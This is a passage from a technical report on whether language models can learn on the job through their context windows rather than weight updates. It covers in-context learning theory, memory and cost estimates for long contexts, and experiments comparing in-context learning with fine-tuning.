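For example, let W be (2, 3), A(x) be (1, 0) and A(C, x) be (1, 1). W maps A(x) to 2 and A(C, x) to 5. The formula adds (3, 0) to W, and the new weights, (5, 3), map A(x) to 5 without the context.

The change has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, 8,192 numbers would therefore specify a change to nearly 17 million weights. Other researchers have deliberately made edits of this form to alter individual facts in language models. Real transformers have blocks with skip connections, for which the equivalence also requires a small added vector.

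The algebra is exact, and in a ten-layer model trained on linear regression the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. But the hardware never performs the update, and the update differs from token to token. If the next token's A(x) is (0, 1), the patched weights (5, 3) give 3, the same as the original weights, so the patch has no effect on that token and it needs its own. Fine-tuning, by contrast, produces one set of weights that is used for every input. Dherin and colleagues conclude that in general no fixed update can represent a context exactly.

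A permanent change to the weights may be able to approximate the effect of context. In a one-layer model, a single permanent patch was fitted to as many as 100 queries, and fitting it to more queries brought it closer to the context's effect on queries outside the set. This illustrates, on a small scale, how something learned in context might move into the weights.

The formula also holds for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, so it cannot by itself show that useful learning takes place. Dherin and colleagues write the successive updates as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additive changes can be written this way. Their comparison with fine-tuning on regression problems is more informative. The implicit updates and fine-tuning reduced the error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions.

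### The argument from imitation

Taken together, the theory makes it plausible that a model adapts within a session, but a year on the job is a much harder test. Critics of substitution argue that a model trained by imitation cannot pass it, however long its context. Their example is a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error:

1. Over a million moves, the program goes from random play to skilled play because an update rule keeps changing its weights.
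2. Developers train a second model to predict the program's moves from the record of its play, and then freeze the second model's weights.
3. The second model can reproduce the kinds of play in the record. To go on improving for another ten million moves, it would have to work out, in the temporary values it computes while running, what millions of weight changes would have done to the program.
4. In practice the only way to find out what millions of learning steps lead to is to run them. Imitating the program's moves does not give the second model its update rule.
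5. A language model stands in the same position toward the people who wrote its training text. It has learned from the results of human learning without acquiring the means, and so it cannot go on building new concepts indefinitely.

Taken literally, the fourth step is too strong. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a model only to predict answers, and it acquired an update rule that kept working when the researchers applied it repeatedly. A deployed model can't repeat the rule indefinitely in this way because it has a fixed number of layers. If each layer performs one step, a longer context supplies more examples but no more steps. The critics accept that context can imitate a few learning steps, but their claim is about millions of steps, each building on the last.

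Suppose a model is trained on text containing no linear algebra, then given a textbook on the subject in its context window. The critics predict that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the book. To understand eigenvectors, it must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication, and it has to work through these steps within its limited number of layers each time it produces a token. A student with the same book would change as she read, and after some weeks she would easily understand a sentence that had meant nothing to her before. In the discussion of the argument, nobody could point to anyone who had run this experiment.

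#### Writing as a way around the limit

The most technical objection is that a model can spread its computation over several passes. It can write down an intermediate result and read it back, which lets information from its last layers return to its first. Once the model has written a good explanation of matrices, later passes might build on it to work out eigenvectors. The KV cache would then partly substitute for updated weights.

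Critics reply that the model's own explanation only makes the textbook longer. The model still has to understand all of it in one pass, and each token it writes reduces a rich internal state to a single word or part of one. This seems to show that writing is an inefficient way to learn, but not that it must fail. Training might teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers and to try a different one when the first doesn't help. People also developed linear algebra slowly and with a lot of writing, although their brains were changing at the same time.

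#### External databases

An agent with a database can record a user's favourite colour and retrieve it years later without any change to its weights. This is consistent with the argument, which concerns new concepts, because the agent looks up the colour using concepts and a search skill it acquired in training. Access to information does not by itself teach new concepts, just as owning unread mathematics books does not teach anyone mathematics. But much of what a new employee has to learn is more like a fact about a user than a new subject such as linear algebra. The bookkeeping assistant, for example, already has the concept of a prepaid expense and needs to know how this firm treats one.

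#### Reinforcement learning

Current models are trained with rewards as well as by imitation. As training tasks get longer, models that learn during a task should score better, so training might teach models how to learn. Critics say their conclusion still holds, because a model with frozen weights would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight updates.

Researchers have tried to train models that learn new games entirely in context, and supporters of this approach point to models that adapted to tasks unlike those in training. Critics object that a model may have learned good moves from its teacher without learning how to improve. A clean test would stop the training record well before the teacher reaches its best play, then check whether the frozen model outperforms everything in the record. One participant in the debate reported a modest, informal success in which a small recurrent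 network, trained to imitate a simple trial-and-error algorithm for 50 steps, kept learning until step 100. That is far short of millions of steps, and recurrent networks carry an internal state forward in a way that standard transformers do not.

#### Periodic distillation

Something like Karpathy's overnight sleep stage could also move what a model learned in context into the weights of a copy or successor. Critics accept that this would count as continual learning, because the weights change, but they doubt that a closed group of models could use it to develop concepts of their own. If the transfer worked, context would be one stage of continual learning rather than a replacement for it.

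### The case for better notes

By contrast, *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, argues that context and memory can substitute for weight updates for most practical purposes, and that current systems disappoint mainly because models are poor at writing and using notes. It proposes that when a model finishes a task, it should write short memories that stay in the context window from then on, along with detailed documentation that it can open when needed.

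Good memory notes are hard to write because the model has to separate what it learned during the task from what it had learned before, and predict how a fresh copy of itself will interpret the notes. The copy also has to ignore notes that aren't relevant. In the author's trials, the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about apples.

The essay proposes to train these abilities with reinforcement learning:

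1. The model attempts a task and writes memories and documentation, whether or not it succeeded.
2. A new copy receives them and attempts another task. As a rough guess, the author would make this a similar task 89% of the time, an unrelated one 10% of the time and the identical one 1% of the time.
3. The reward combines the scores on all the tasks, minus a penalty for long memories.
4. Over longer chains of tasks, the model also learns to correct and delete old notes.

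The similar tasks reward the model for writing notes that generalise, like the broader wording of the accountant's rule. The unrelated tasks teach it not to apply a note everywhere. This training changes the weights before release, but it teaches the model how to take notes, while the lessons of a particular job stay in text.

The author also estimates, using numbers invented for illustration, how long the notes would fit in the context window. If half of a million-token window is reserved for the current task, 500,000 tokens are left for memories. Ten tasks a day at 1,000 tokens each would fill that space in 50 days, while 1,000 tokens a day in total would take more than a year. By then a newer model should be available to take over the notes and compress them. Gains in general ability would come only from these new models. The author describes the training loop as an untested sketch.

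This proposal avoids part of the imitation argument because it rewards the model for writing notes that improve later work, not for copying a learner. But the model is still limited in what it can understand in one pass. A commenter on the essay gave the example of chess, saying that a model can learn the rules from its context but cannot learn to play like the best humans from the amount of data they use. The author replied that a model could write down its mistakes and the reasons for them, so that the next copy would play better. That would be an improvement, but the commenter was asking about skills that notes cannot usefully contain.

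Storage does not seem to be the obstacle. The same commenter estimated that a provider could give each user 85 gigabytes of private state for about $10 per million output tokens, and thinks this is more than enough for a deep skill. Nobody yet has a method for filling that space with skill rather than information to look up.

### What training actually finds

Both sides are arguing partly about what is possible, which doesn't show what trained models actually do. A language model with a scratchpad could in principle follow the steps of any computer program, including a learning algorithm, but that doesn't make this a realistic way for it to learn bookkeeping. Von Oswald and colleagues raised the same problem about parallel work by Akyürek and colleagues. Both groups had constructed weights that perform gradient descent, but it was unclear whether training would ever produce the weights Akyürek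 and colleagues described. The simpler construction by von Oswald and colleagues did appear in training, but in small models and on regression problems that all had the same form.

The critics' conclusion has a similar gap, because a limit on what a model can compute in one pass does not establish what it could be trained to do over many passes with writing in between. The theory also does not establish how often ordinary jobs require a concept missing from the training text. One critic argues that a model trained on billions of lines of code can finish an eight-hour programming task by recombining what it knows, without learning anything new. If so, much paid work may need no new concepts, and a model with good notes could do it even if the critics are right about linear algebra.

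## How much work experience fits in a context window, and what it costs

If much ordinary work needs no concepts beyond those in the training text, a model might learn a job by keeping a record of it in the context window. But the record has to fit, and the memory and computation cost money. Published estimates of how much work fits in a million tokens range from half an hour to more than a month, mostly because they assume different kinds of record.

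### Tokens in a day of work

Epoch AI assumes that work experience is recorded as screenshots, at two images a second and 250 tokens per image. At that rate, a million tokens cover 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes. Ten billion tokens cover about eight months of continuous recording, or 694 eight-hour days, which is nearly three years of a normal job.

The estimate of 250 tokens per image is reasonable for a coarse image. Google Cloud counts 258 in its live conversation service but 1,120 in one of its image models, which would make a million tokens last seven and a half minutes. The frame rate matters more. A bookkeeper's screen rarely changes twice a second, and taking one screenshot every ten seconds would extend the 33 minutes to 11 hours.

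Epoch AI's text-only estimate is far lower. It assumes a person reads 30,000 tokens a day, or about three research papers, and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, 125 words a minute. The thinking adds 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. Epoch AI rounds the total of 90,000 tokens up to 100,000 a day, which comes to 36 million over a 360-day year. Over 240 working days, it would be 24 million.

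A participant in an online discussion of Amodei's views assumed 30,000 tokens a day, so 15 million tokens would hold 500 days. His daily figure matches Epoch AI's for reading alone, without thinking. He had in mind the model's notes on its own work, which can be much shorter than a transcript.

| Kind of record | Tokens per working day | 1 million tokens hold | 15 million tokens hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
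| Two screenshots a second, for eight hours | 14.4 million | 33 minutes | 1 day |
| Audio at Google's 25 tokens a second, for eight hours | 720,000 | 1.4 days | 21 days |
| Text, including thoughts | 100,000 | 10 days | 150 days |
| Text, at the lower estimate | 30,000 | 33 days | 500 days |

A three-hour interview takes about 270,000 tokens as audio and perhaps 30,000 as a transcript. But the transcript omits the pauses and tone of voice that Patel's video editor works with.

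All these figures are for a human's day. An agent may use tokens much faster because it writes out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, can produce 128,000 tokens in one reply, which is more than Epoch AI's estimate for a person's whole day.

### The memory

The size of the KV cache, the main memory cost of a long context, depends on a model's dimensions. Companies seldom publish these for their flagships, so the usual example is still Llama 3 70B. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives it 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, which are separate sets of keys and values. Each key or value is a list of 128 numbers, a figure that *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) confirms for the 3.1 version. At two bytes per number, one token needs

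2 (key and value) × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

or about 328 kilobytes, in line with Patel's earlier figure of 320. A million tokens then take 328 gigabytes, and a year of text at Epoch AI's rate takes 11.8 terabytes. The model's 70 billion weights take only 140 gigabytes.

An independent figure supports the method. The start-up Magic said that a 100-million-token cache for Llama 3.1 405B would need 638 of Nvidia's H100 chips (quoted in Willison, 2024). The same formula, with that model's 126 layers and 80 gigabytes per chip, gives 645.

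This calculation shows only the scale of the problem, because Llama 3 70B accepted just 8,000 tokens. A year of text for one user would fill most of the roughly 14 terabytes of fast memory in an Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips. The same space could hold a million tokens for each of 36 users.

### The computation

With ordinary attention, a model compares each token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows in proportion to the context. The total attention work grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the text quadruples it. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* says the 10-millionth token takes a million times longer to process than the 10th.

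That is true only of attention. Each token also passes through the weights, which takes the same amount of computation whatever the context length. In a model with Llama 3 70B's dimensions, the weights take about 140 billion operations per token, and attention takes about 2.6 million for each earlier token. The two are equal at a context of about 53,000 tokens. For the whole model, the 10-millionth token therefore takes about 190 times as much computation as the 10th.

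Reading all 36 million tokens of a year's work would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations. That is roughly 1/22,000 of the computation Meta used to train Llama 3 405B, but it is a lot for one customer.

### How developers cut the cost

With prompt caching, the provider keeps the KV cache after a request, so if the next request begins with the same text, the model processes only what is new. The cache stays as large as before, and each new token still has to attend to all of it. Caching also works better when the firm adds to the end of a record than when it edits earlier text. If the firm changes an old bookkeeping rule near the beginning, the model has to reprocess everything after the change.

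Sparse attention reduces computation by having each token attend to only a selected part of the context. If the model selects 2,000 tokens out of a million, the main attention step shrinks 500-fold, but selecting them also takes computation. In the Chinese developer DeepSeek's version, a small indexer scores every token against every earlier one, according to a New Stack report that SoylentNews reposted in May 2026, so the selection step still grows with the square of the context length. Subquadratic, a Miami start-up, claims to have removed this growth too. Its December 2026 announcement, *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*, reports, from the company's own measurements, 575 times fewer operations per attention layer than ordinary attention at four million tokens. The reported wait for the first word of a reply is 10 seconds at one million tokens and 45 seconds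 at four million, which is close to proportional.

Sparse attention does not necessarily save memory, because the model may have to keep every token available for selection. Compressed caches reduce memory use by storing fewer numbers per token or fewer bytes per number. Llama 3 stores fewer numbers per token by having its 64 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values, so its cache is an eighth of the size it would be if each head had its own set.

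Hybrid models use full attention in only some of their layers. The other layers might attend to a fixed number of recent tokens or compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary, so the compute they use per token stays constant as the context grows.

Combining these methods could greatly reduce the memory needed. Suppose a model with Llama 3 70B's dimensions stored 512 numbers per token in each layer instead of Llama's 2,048, used one byte for each number, and kept full attention in only every fourth layer. The part of the cache that grows with context length would shrink 32-fold, to about 10 kilobytes per token. A year of text would then take about 370 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of five H100s.

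NVIDIA reports that layers with constant compute per token become much less effective than full attention as the context grows, because they drop details that would have helped later predictions. NVIDIA was promoting an alternative that trains on the context, but the loss is hard to avoid because a fixed-size summary cannot hold everything in a text of unlimited length.

### What a full window costs in late 2026

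The leading developers mostly sell windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1.05 million, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a million. EconoTimes' *NEAR AI Catalog Entry Gives Claude Fable 5.2 a One-Million-Token Context Window* (November 2026) reported the same size for its successor, based on a third-party catalogue.

Their prices for long inputs differ. OpenAI doubles its input and cache prices for the whole request once the input passes 272,000 tokens. Google does the same above 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it lists no such increase for the newer Gemini 4 models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reported that Anthropic charged double for long inputs when it released the model in February 2026. Anthropic dropped the surcharge in March.

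| Model | Reading 900,000 new tokens | Reusing 900,000 cached tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $18.00 | $1.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $9.00 | $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $3.60 | $0.36 |

Whether this is affordable depends on caching. Suppose the bookkeeping assistant includes 900,000 tokens of past work in each of 100 model calls a day. With Fable 5.1, processing those tokens afresh each time would cost $900 a day. Storing them once in a one-hour cache costs $18, and reading them from the cache for the other 99 calls costs about $22, provided that no gap between calls exceeds an hour. The total is about $40 a day, or just under $10,000 over 240 working days, excluding new text and replies. The same usage costs about $200 a day with GPT-6 Astra.

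That money buys the assistant nine days of experience at Epoch AI's rate, or a month at the lower rate. If Anthropic offered a window of 36 million tokens at the same prices, each call would cost $9 with caching and $360 without. The actual price would probably be higher, because each call would occupy far more memory.

Smaller companies sell longer windows. Subquadratic opened a test version of a 12-million-token model in May 2026 and said that a 50-million-token model would follow soon, but the model it launched in December takes four million. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Refiant goes where rivals only promised with a 10 million-token AI model* (2026) reported on Protea, a group of models whose longest window is 10 million tokens. In theory, 12 million tokens could hold Epoch AI's text record for the six months that Patel's editor had been in the job, counting only working days.

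### Whether windows are still growing

In 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the longest context windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, with a 90% interval of 10-fold to 50-fold. Meta's Llama 4 Scout reached 10 million tokens in April 2025. Growing 30-fold a year from there, the longest window would have been about 1.6 billion tokens by October 2026, and even at 10-fold it would have passed 300 million. Subquadratic's 12-million-token window is only slightly longer than Scout's, so that growth has not continued.

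The 30-fold figure was probably somewhat high. Epoch AI fitted its line to models whose windows were among the ten longest at release. Its data start in May 2023, so almost any early model qualified, including a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a 4,000-token window. The record alone grew about 14-fold a year, from Claude 2's 100,000 tokens in July 2023 to Scout's 10 million. That growth was still fast, but it also stopped.

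Context windows have grown since GPT-4 Turbo offered 128,000 tokens. Gemini 1.5 Pro offered two million in May 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved from 128,000 and 200,000 to about a million. Patel therefore understated the change when he told Amodei in February 2026 that windows had stayed in roughly the same range for two years after GPT-4 Turbo. But the evidence supports the narrower claim that the leading developers' maximum stopped rising after mid-2024. Since then, the others have caught up with Google and a full window has become cheaper to use.

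### Whether the obstacle is engineering

When Patel raised this, Amodei answered that it "is an engineering and inference problem." He said developers have to train models on longer texts and then serve them, and that serving is difficult because the whole KV cache has to sit in the chips' memory. He added that he no longer follows the details.

The memory calculations partly support him. They don't rule out a year of text, since a 2024 design could hold it in one rack and known methods might reduce that to a few chips. But a company short of chips has good reason to serve 36 ordinary customers before one with a year-long record. According to Epoch AI, Google DeepMind had a working 10-million-token version of Gemini 1.5 Pro and chose not to release it because it was too expensive to run.

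But calling the problem "engineering" understates its difficulty. The methods with the largest savings make the model ignore or compress part of its context, and it is a research question whether the model can do that without losing the lessons in a year of work. Training on long contexts is also hard. Patel suggested that longer training texts would mean fewer of them for the same computing budget, and Amodei agreed that a model may do worse when it serves contexts longer than those it trained on. Nine months after the interview, Anthropic's own window was still a million tokens. The company may see little demand for more, so this doesn't refute him, but it gives no sign that the engineering is nearly done.

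Even with the memory problem solved, the harder part of replacing continual learning would remain, because a model does not necessarily use all the experience that fits in its context window. Epoch AI itself warns that models can lose coherence on inputs well short of their limit. It also points out that firms would have to record much more of their work in digital form, and no human worker writes down the largest item in its text estimate, six hours of thought a day. The accountant's correction takes up perhaps 30 tokens of a 36-million-token year, but when the insurance premium arrives, the model still has to find the correction among everything else and recognize that it applies.

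## Controlled experiments: the same information in context and in weights

Researchers can test directly whether a lesson like the accountant's is more useful in the context window or in the weights. They invent information, put it in the prompt of one copy of a model, fine-tune another copy on it, and ask both copies the same questions. The information has to be invented because the model could otherwise answer correctly from its original training.

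### The reversal curse

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. When the name always came before the description in training, the models did not learn to supply the name from the description. Berglund and colleagues called this failure to learn "B is A" from "A is B" the reversal curse.

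The direction of training helps explain the failure. Fine-tuning on the sentence about Barrington trains the model to produce the film after the name, but not the name after the film. If the sentence is in the context window instead, the model can find the film and read the name next to it. A bookkeeping assistant trained on "Harbour Lane is our insurer" might similarly fail when asked who the insurer is, but answer easily with the sentence in context.

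### Facts and what follows from them

Berglund and colleagues had mentioned only briefly that models did better when the sentences were in context. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues studied the difference systematically in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (May 2025). Most of their experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. They either fine-tuned it on a set of documents for 200 to 1,000 steps or joined the documents together and placed them before the question. They scored the model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the correct answer and to several wrong ones.

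The first test used the celebrities. The model had to choose the right name from four options, so guessing would score about 25%. It scored close to 100% with the whole dataset in context, but close to zero after fine-tuning. The training data also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always preferred those names, whatever the description. Fine-tuning had therefore failed to teach the model the reversed fact and had also given it a bias that pushed its score below chance.

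The other main datasets used nonsense words, to rule out prior knowledge:

- One contained 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples with different opening words. The test asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp.
- Another had 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The model had to pick the conclusion, "All troff are yomp", from six candidates.
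- The largest described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. The facts came from the real world, but the researchers replaced every noun, verb and adjective. If gruds (dogs) are abmes (mammals) and abmes are rony (warm-blooded), then gruds are rony. The wrong answers were true of something else in the dataset, so the model could not succeed just by picking familiar words.

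In-context learning did better on all of them. Its lead was large on the syllogisms, smaller on the nonsense comparisons and moderate on the articles. It barely helped with the hardest questions, which were about categories that the articles described only by naming the larger category each belonged to.

Fine-tuning did generalise in some cases. It did better than guessing on the syllogisms, perhaps because word association can also lead to some valid conclusions. The same was true of reversals in the articles, where other facts could support the answer. A model trained on "birds include eagles" may work out that eagles are birds if it has also read that eagles have wings. This is encouraging for fine-tuning on real work, since the facts about a firm are usually connected in this way. With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on some types of question,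 including syllogisms.

The experiments also showed limits to in-context learning. On the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because the documents repeated one another and partly because longer contexts caused interference. In-context learning still beat fine-tuning on those datasets, although the fine-tuned model had seen more text. In-context learning did much worse on the celebrity test when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense.

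A preliminary experiment tested a procedure instead of facts. Lampinen and colleagues invented an operation on mathematical expressions that resembles taking a derivative. It turns 35ˣ into x³⁵ and sin(x) into meep(x), and turns a product of two expressions into the original product plus the product of their transformed versions:

35ˣ · sin(x) → sin(x) · 35ˣ + x³⁵ · meep(x)

The model then had to transform combinations it had not seen. In-context learning generally did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples. With more examples, in-context learning hardly changed, while fine-tuning kept improving.

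### Putting the inferences into the training data

Lampinen and colleagues also found a way to repair much of the weakness in fine-tuning:

1. A model rewrites each training sentence in other words and, where possible, in reverse.
2. It then receives the whole training set in context, together with one document from the set, and writes out what follows from combining them.
3. The researchers add this text to the original documents and fine-tune on everything.

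Fine-tuning on the expanded data scored about as well as in-context learning on the celebrities and often better on the other datasets. It improved even on reworded versions of facts that were already in the training data. It worked best when the researchers split the articles into single sentences. They think splitting helps because a model learns little from a sentence it could already predict from the one before.

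The fine-tuned model no longer has to make the inference, because a model has already made it in context and training on the resulting text stores it in the weights. That reasoning has to be done before anyone asks a question, and the questions may need other inferences. The method also helped less with the invented derivative. With eight examples, adding a note that identified the kind of expression helped only if the note came before the answer. This suggests that writing the note first helped the model at test time, and that its grasp of the procedure had not improved much.

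Lampinen argues in the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that a model can often learn a new task in context, but there is still no universal method for transferring that knowledge to other contexts. Developers cannot train a model on documents generated from every conversation. Methods based on self-generated data and self-distillation are meant to make the transfer more practical.

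### Learning an invented language

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Ghosh, Das and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to fine-tuning. They tested whether a model could learn the grammar of an artificial language from samples of it.

One of their languages consists of strings of digits. Its grammar allows short blocks such as 31 or 123, 65 or 645, and 87 or 987, and further rules determine how the blocks can be ordered. For example, 65, 87 and 31 can form the sequence 658731. Higher-level rules combine such sequences into longer ones. A model receives only finished strings and has to learn the pattern from them.

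Ghosh and colleagues compared the probability the model gave new, valid strings with the probability it gave strings that were wrong by a single edit, such as one extra digit. The score is roughly the chance that a valid string gets a higher probability than a faulty one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They argue this is fairer than comparing the probabilities of valid strings alone, because a model may give faulty strings just as high a probability.

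The experiments covered 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. Fine-tuning brought all of them above 0.99 when given enough training strings, such as 512. In-context learning varied much more. With up to 32 examples, the most that every model could fit, family averages ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Fine-tuning also beat in-context learning in most models when both used the same number of examples, and the gap grew with more examples. In three models, including Qwen-2.5-7B, in-context learning came close to fine-tuning.

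Next, Ghosh and colleagues changed one to five of the grammar's rules and tested the models on strings from the new languages. Fine-tuning and in-context learning now did about equally well, and both worked only on the language closest to the original.

In-context learning also depended more than fine-tuning on which symbols were used. When the researchers kept the grammar but replaced the digits with tokens the models had barely seen in their original training, in-context learning did worst of all, while fine-tuning was less affected.

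### Why the verdicts differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Fine-tuning makes text like the training text more probable, and Ghosh and colleagues measured whether new text of the same kind had become more probable than near misses. Lampinen and colleagues asked for statements that followed from the training text but looked different from it. The bookkeeping assistant needs both abilities, since recognising which account an invoice usually belongs to is more like learning the grammar, while working out that a rule about prepaid software also covers insurance is more like the syllogisms.

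The two studies also test different kinds of generalisation beyond the training data. A reversed fact follows logically from the original, but strings from an old grammar contain no information about which rules the researchers will change next, so both ways of learning had little evidence to generalise from. The tie between them therefore does not contradict the advantage that Lampinen and colleagues found for learning in context.

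The controls differ too. Both studies invented their material to exclude prior knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues also gave both methods the same strings and no instructions, since models may interpret instructions differently. Omitting instructions makes the comparison cleaner but removes an aid that helps in practice. Lampinen and colleagues could tell their model to use the documents to answer the question, while the models that learned the grammar had not been trained to follow instructions. Neither study gave the two methods equal computation, and Ghosh and colleagues allowed fine-tuning up to 50 passes through the data.

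The results agree more closely on unfamiliar symbols, which weakened in-context learning in both studies. This could matter at a firm whose records are full of part numbers and account codes, but it is unclear how much of the problem remains in the larger models firms now use.

Ghosh and colleagues blame much of the earlier disagreement on uneven comparisons. Some researchers had used models of different sizes or different numbers of examples, and Yin and colleagues had fine-tuned for only one pass through the data. But when Ghosh and colleagues repeated an earlier comparison on ordinary English sentences, fine-tuning also did better outside the training distribution. They attribute this to flaws in the natural-language data, but it is still a reason to be cautious about assuming that the tie on artificial languages would hold in ordinary work.

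### Hundreds and thousands of examples

A model that has worked for a year might have thousands of examples to learn from. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that many examples are useful in context, mainly on classification tasks. In Banking-77, for instance, the model must match a customer's message, such as "My physical card is not working", to one of 77 types of request.

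Llama-2-7B's original context window of about 4,000 tokens could fit about 100 Banking-77 examples, and the model scored 56% with them. A version adapted to 80,000 tokens scored 88% with 1,750 examples. Across the five sorting tasks, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised the adapted version's accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points. On some tasks, accuracy was still rising at 2,000 examples.

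Most of the benefit came with fewer examples, however. The 80,000-token version needed only 75 examples to reach 95% of its best score on a task with 6 categories, and 1,000 on Clinic-150, which has 151 categories. Bertsch and colleagues also tried two much stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, with 50 to 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. Both levelled off quite early, and part of their improvement came from learning which category names were allowed. Bertsch and colleagues also report that Agarwal and colleagues (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 improved with many examples, at both classifying and generating text.

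Fine-tuning overtook in-context learning on most of the sorting tasks, but usually only when it could use far more examples than fit in the context window. Clinic-150 was an exception, because fine-tuning never did better there with the same number of examples. These results are for full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. On most tasks, the cheaper method LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, never caught up with in-context learning, even with more data. The comparison favoured fine-tuning, because the researchers chose the version of each trained model that scored best on the test questions.

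*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that fine-tuning overtook in-context learning much sooner. Across 23 varied reasoning and language tasks, fine-tuning often did better with only 10 to 100 examples. A likely reason is that a model learning to sort messages into 151 categories needs examples of every category, whereas many other tasks have only a few possible answers. Fine-tuning the model on questions preceded by worked examples did at least as well as the better of fine-tuning alone and in-context learning alone. A smaller model trained this way often beat a larger model that used only context.

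In a different set of tasks, *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example of in-context learning levelling off:

| Examples in context | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 42.4% |
| 4 | 77.7% |
| 8 | 85.1% |
| 16 | 89.3% |
| 32 | 89.6% |

Ordinary weight training was still improving at 32 examples. In context, the first few examples therefore help much more than later ones, which suits an assistant that has to act on a single correction but not one that has to keep improving for a year.

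#### Looking up or learning

Extra examples could help a model form a better general rule, or they could make it more likely that one of them resembles the new case. To find out which, Bertsch and colleagues let each block of examples attend only to itself, its nearest neighbours and the first block, while the question could still attend to everything. With blocks of 50 examples, the model recovered 95% of its normal performance on Banking-77. So it seems to have gained mainly by looking up similar cases rather than by working out a rule from the whole collection.

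Searching for relevant examples can provide some of the benefit of a longer context. With one example in context, choosing it by keyword search instead of at random raised accuracy on Banking-77 by 51.5 points. With 1,500 examples, the advantage fell to 4.9 points, because a random selection of that size already included many potentially useful ones.

The order of the examples mattered more than simple lookup would suggest. Grouping them by category cut one model's accuracy on Clinic-150 by 25.7 points when it had 1,169 examples. This could be a problem for real work records, where similar tasks often appear together, such as payroll at the end of the month.

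Bertsch and colleagues also tested recall by asking about examples already in the context. With 50 or more examples in context, the Llama-2 models gave the right category about 98% of the time. In nearly all fine-tuning runs, the model learned its training examples perfectly. Both methods therefore repeat known examples well on a dataset of this size.

### Interference and forgetting

Text in the context window isn't overwritten the way weights can be, but earlier text can still interfere with later learning. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) gave transformers examples of a straight-line relationship followed by examples of a curved one. The more straight-line examples came first, the worse the models predicted the curve. Additional curved examples reduced the error, but each helped less than the last. The bookkeeping assistant might have similar trouble in April,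 when the firm starts booking small prepaid costs immediately but the context is still full of cases handled under the old rule.

A longer context may not remove interference between tasks. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) proves that, in simplified linear attention, more examples reduce random error but do not remove the error caused by other tasks. Later tasks that resemble an earlier one interfere with it most. Kang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, claim that learning a sequence of tasks in context reduces catastrophic forgetting. Both papers may be right, since learning in context can avoid the severe losses caused by overwriting weights and still suffer from interference.

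In the ICML 2026 talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan, a Google DeepMind researcher who also worked on the experiments with Lampinen, proposed that context could reduce forgetting when a model's weights are updated. Chan suggested that in-context learning helps the model infer which task it is doing, which makes it possible to target the updates better. For example, if the context makes clear that a correction concerns prepaid costs, training on it might mostly change how the model handles prepaid costs and leave payroll alone. The abstract mentions new results but gives no figures, so for now this is best treated as a promising hypothesis.

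Experiments on small image-recognition networks give some support to a similar idea. *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) compared eight methods of learning to recognise handwritten digits in stages. The methods that used a signal about the current task to set the network's weights avoided forgetting, while those without such a signal forgot a lot. The signal has to carry enough information to tell the tasks apart, which takes 3 bits for eight equally likely tasks. A language model in use would usually have to infer the task, and its tasks are less clearly separated than sets of digits.

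Even if Chan is right, context would help weight updates rather than replace them. Ku, Griffiths and Chan offer a biological analogy for learning in weights and in context in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in transformers*. Genes adapt a species to stable features of its environment over generations, while an individual adapts to changing conditions during its life. By the same reasoning, a model should hold the general principles of accounting in its weights and a client's latest preference in context.

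### Which method does better at what

| Ability | Better method | Main evidence | Qualification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall of the material | Roughly even | About 98% in context and nearly always perfect after fine-tuning, in the tests by Bertsch and colleagues | Context did somewhat better on reworded facts in the tests by Lampinen and colleagues |
| Inference from new facts | Context | Close to 100% on reversed celebrity facts, against close to zero after fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on generated inferences often did as well or better |
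| Skill with much data | Usually weights | Fine-tuning above 0.99 on the artificial language; best scores on most sorting tasks | In-context learning held its own on Clinic-150 |
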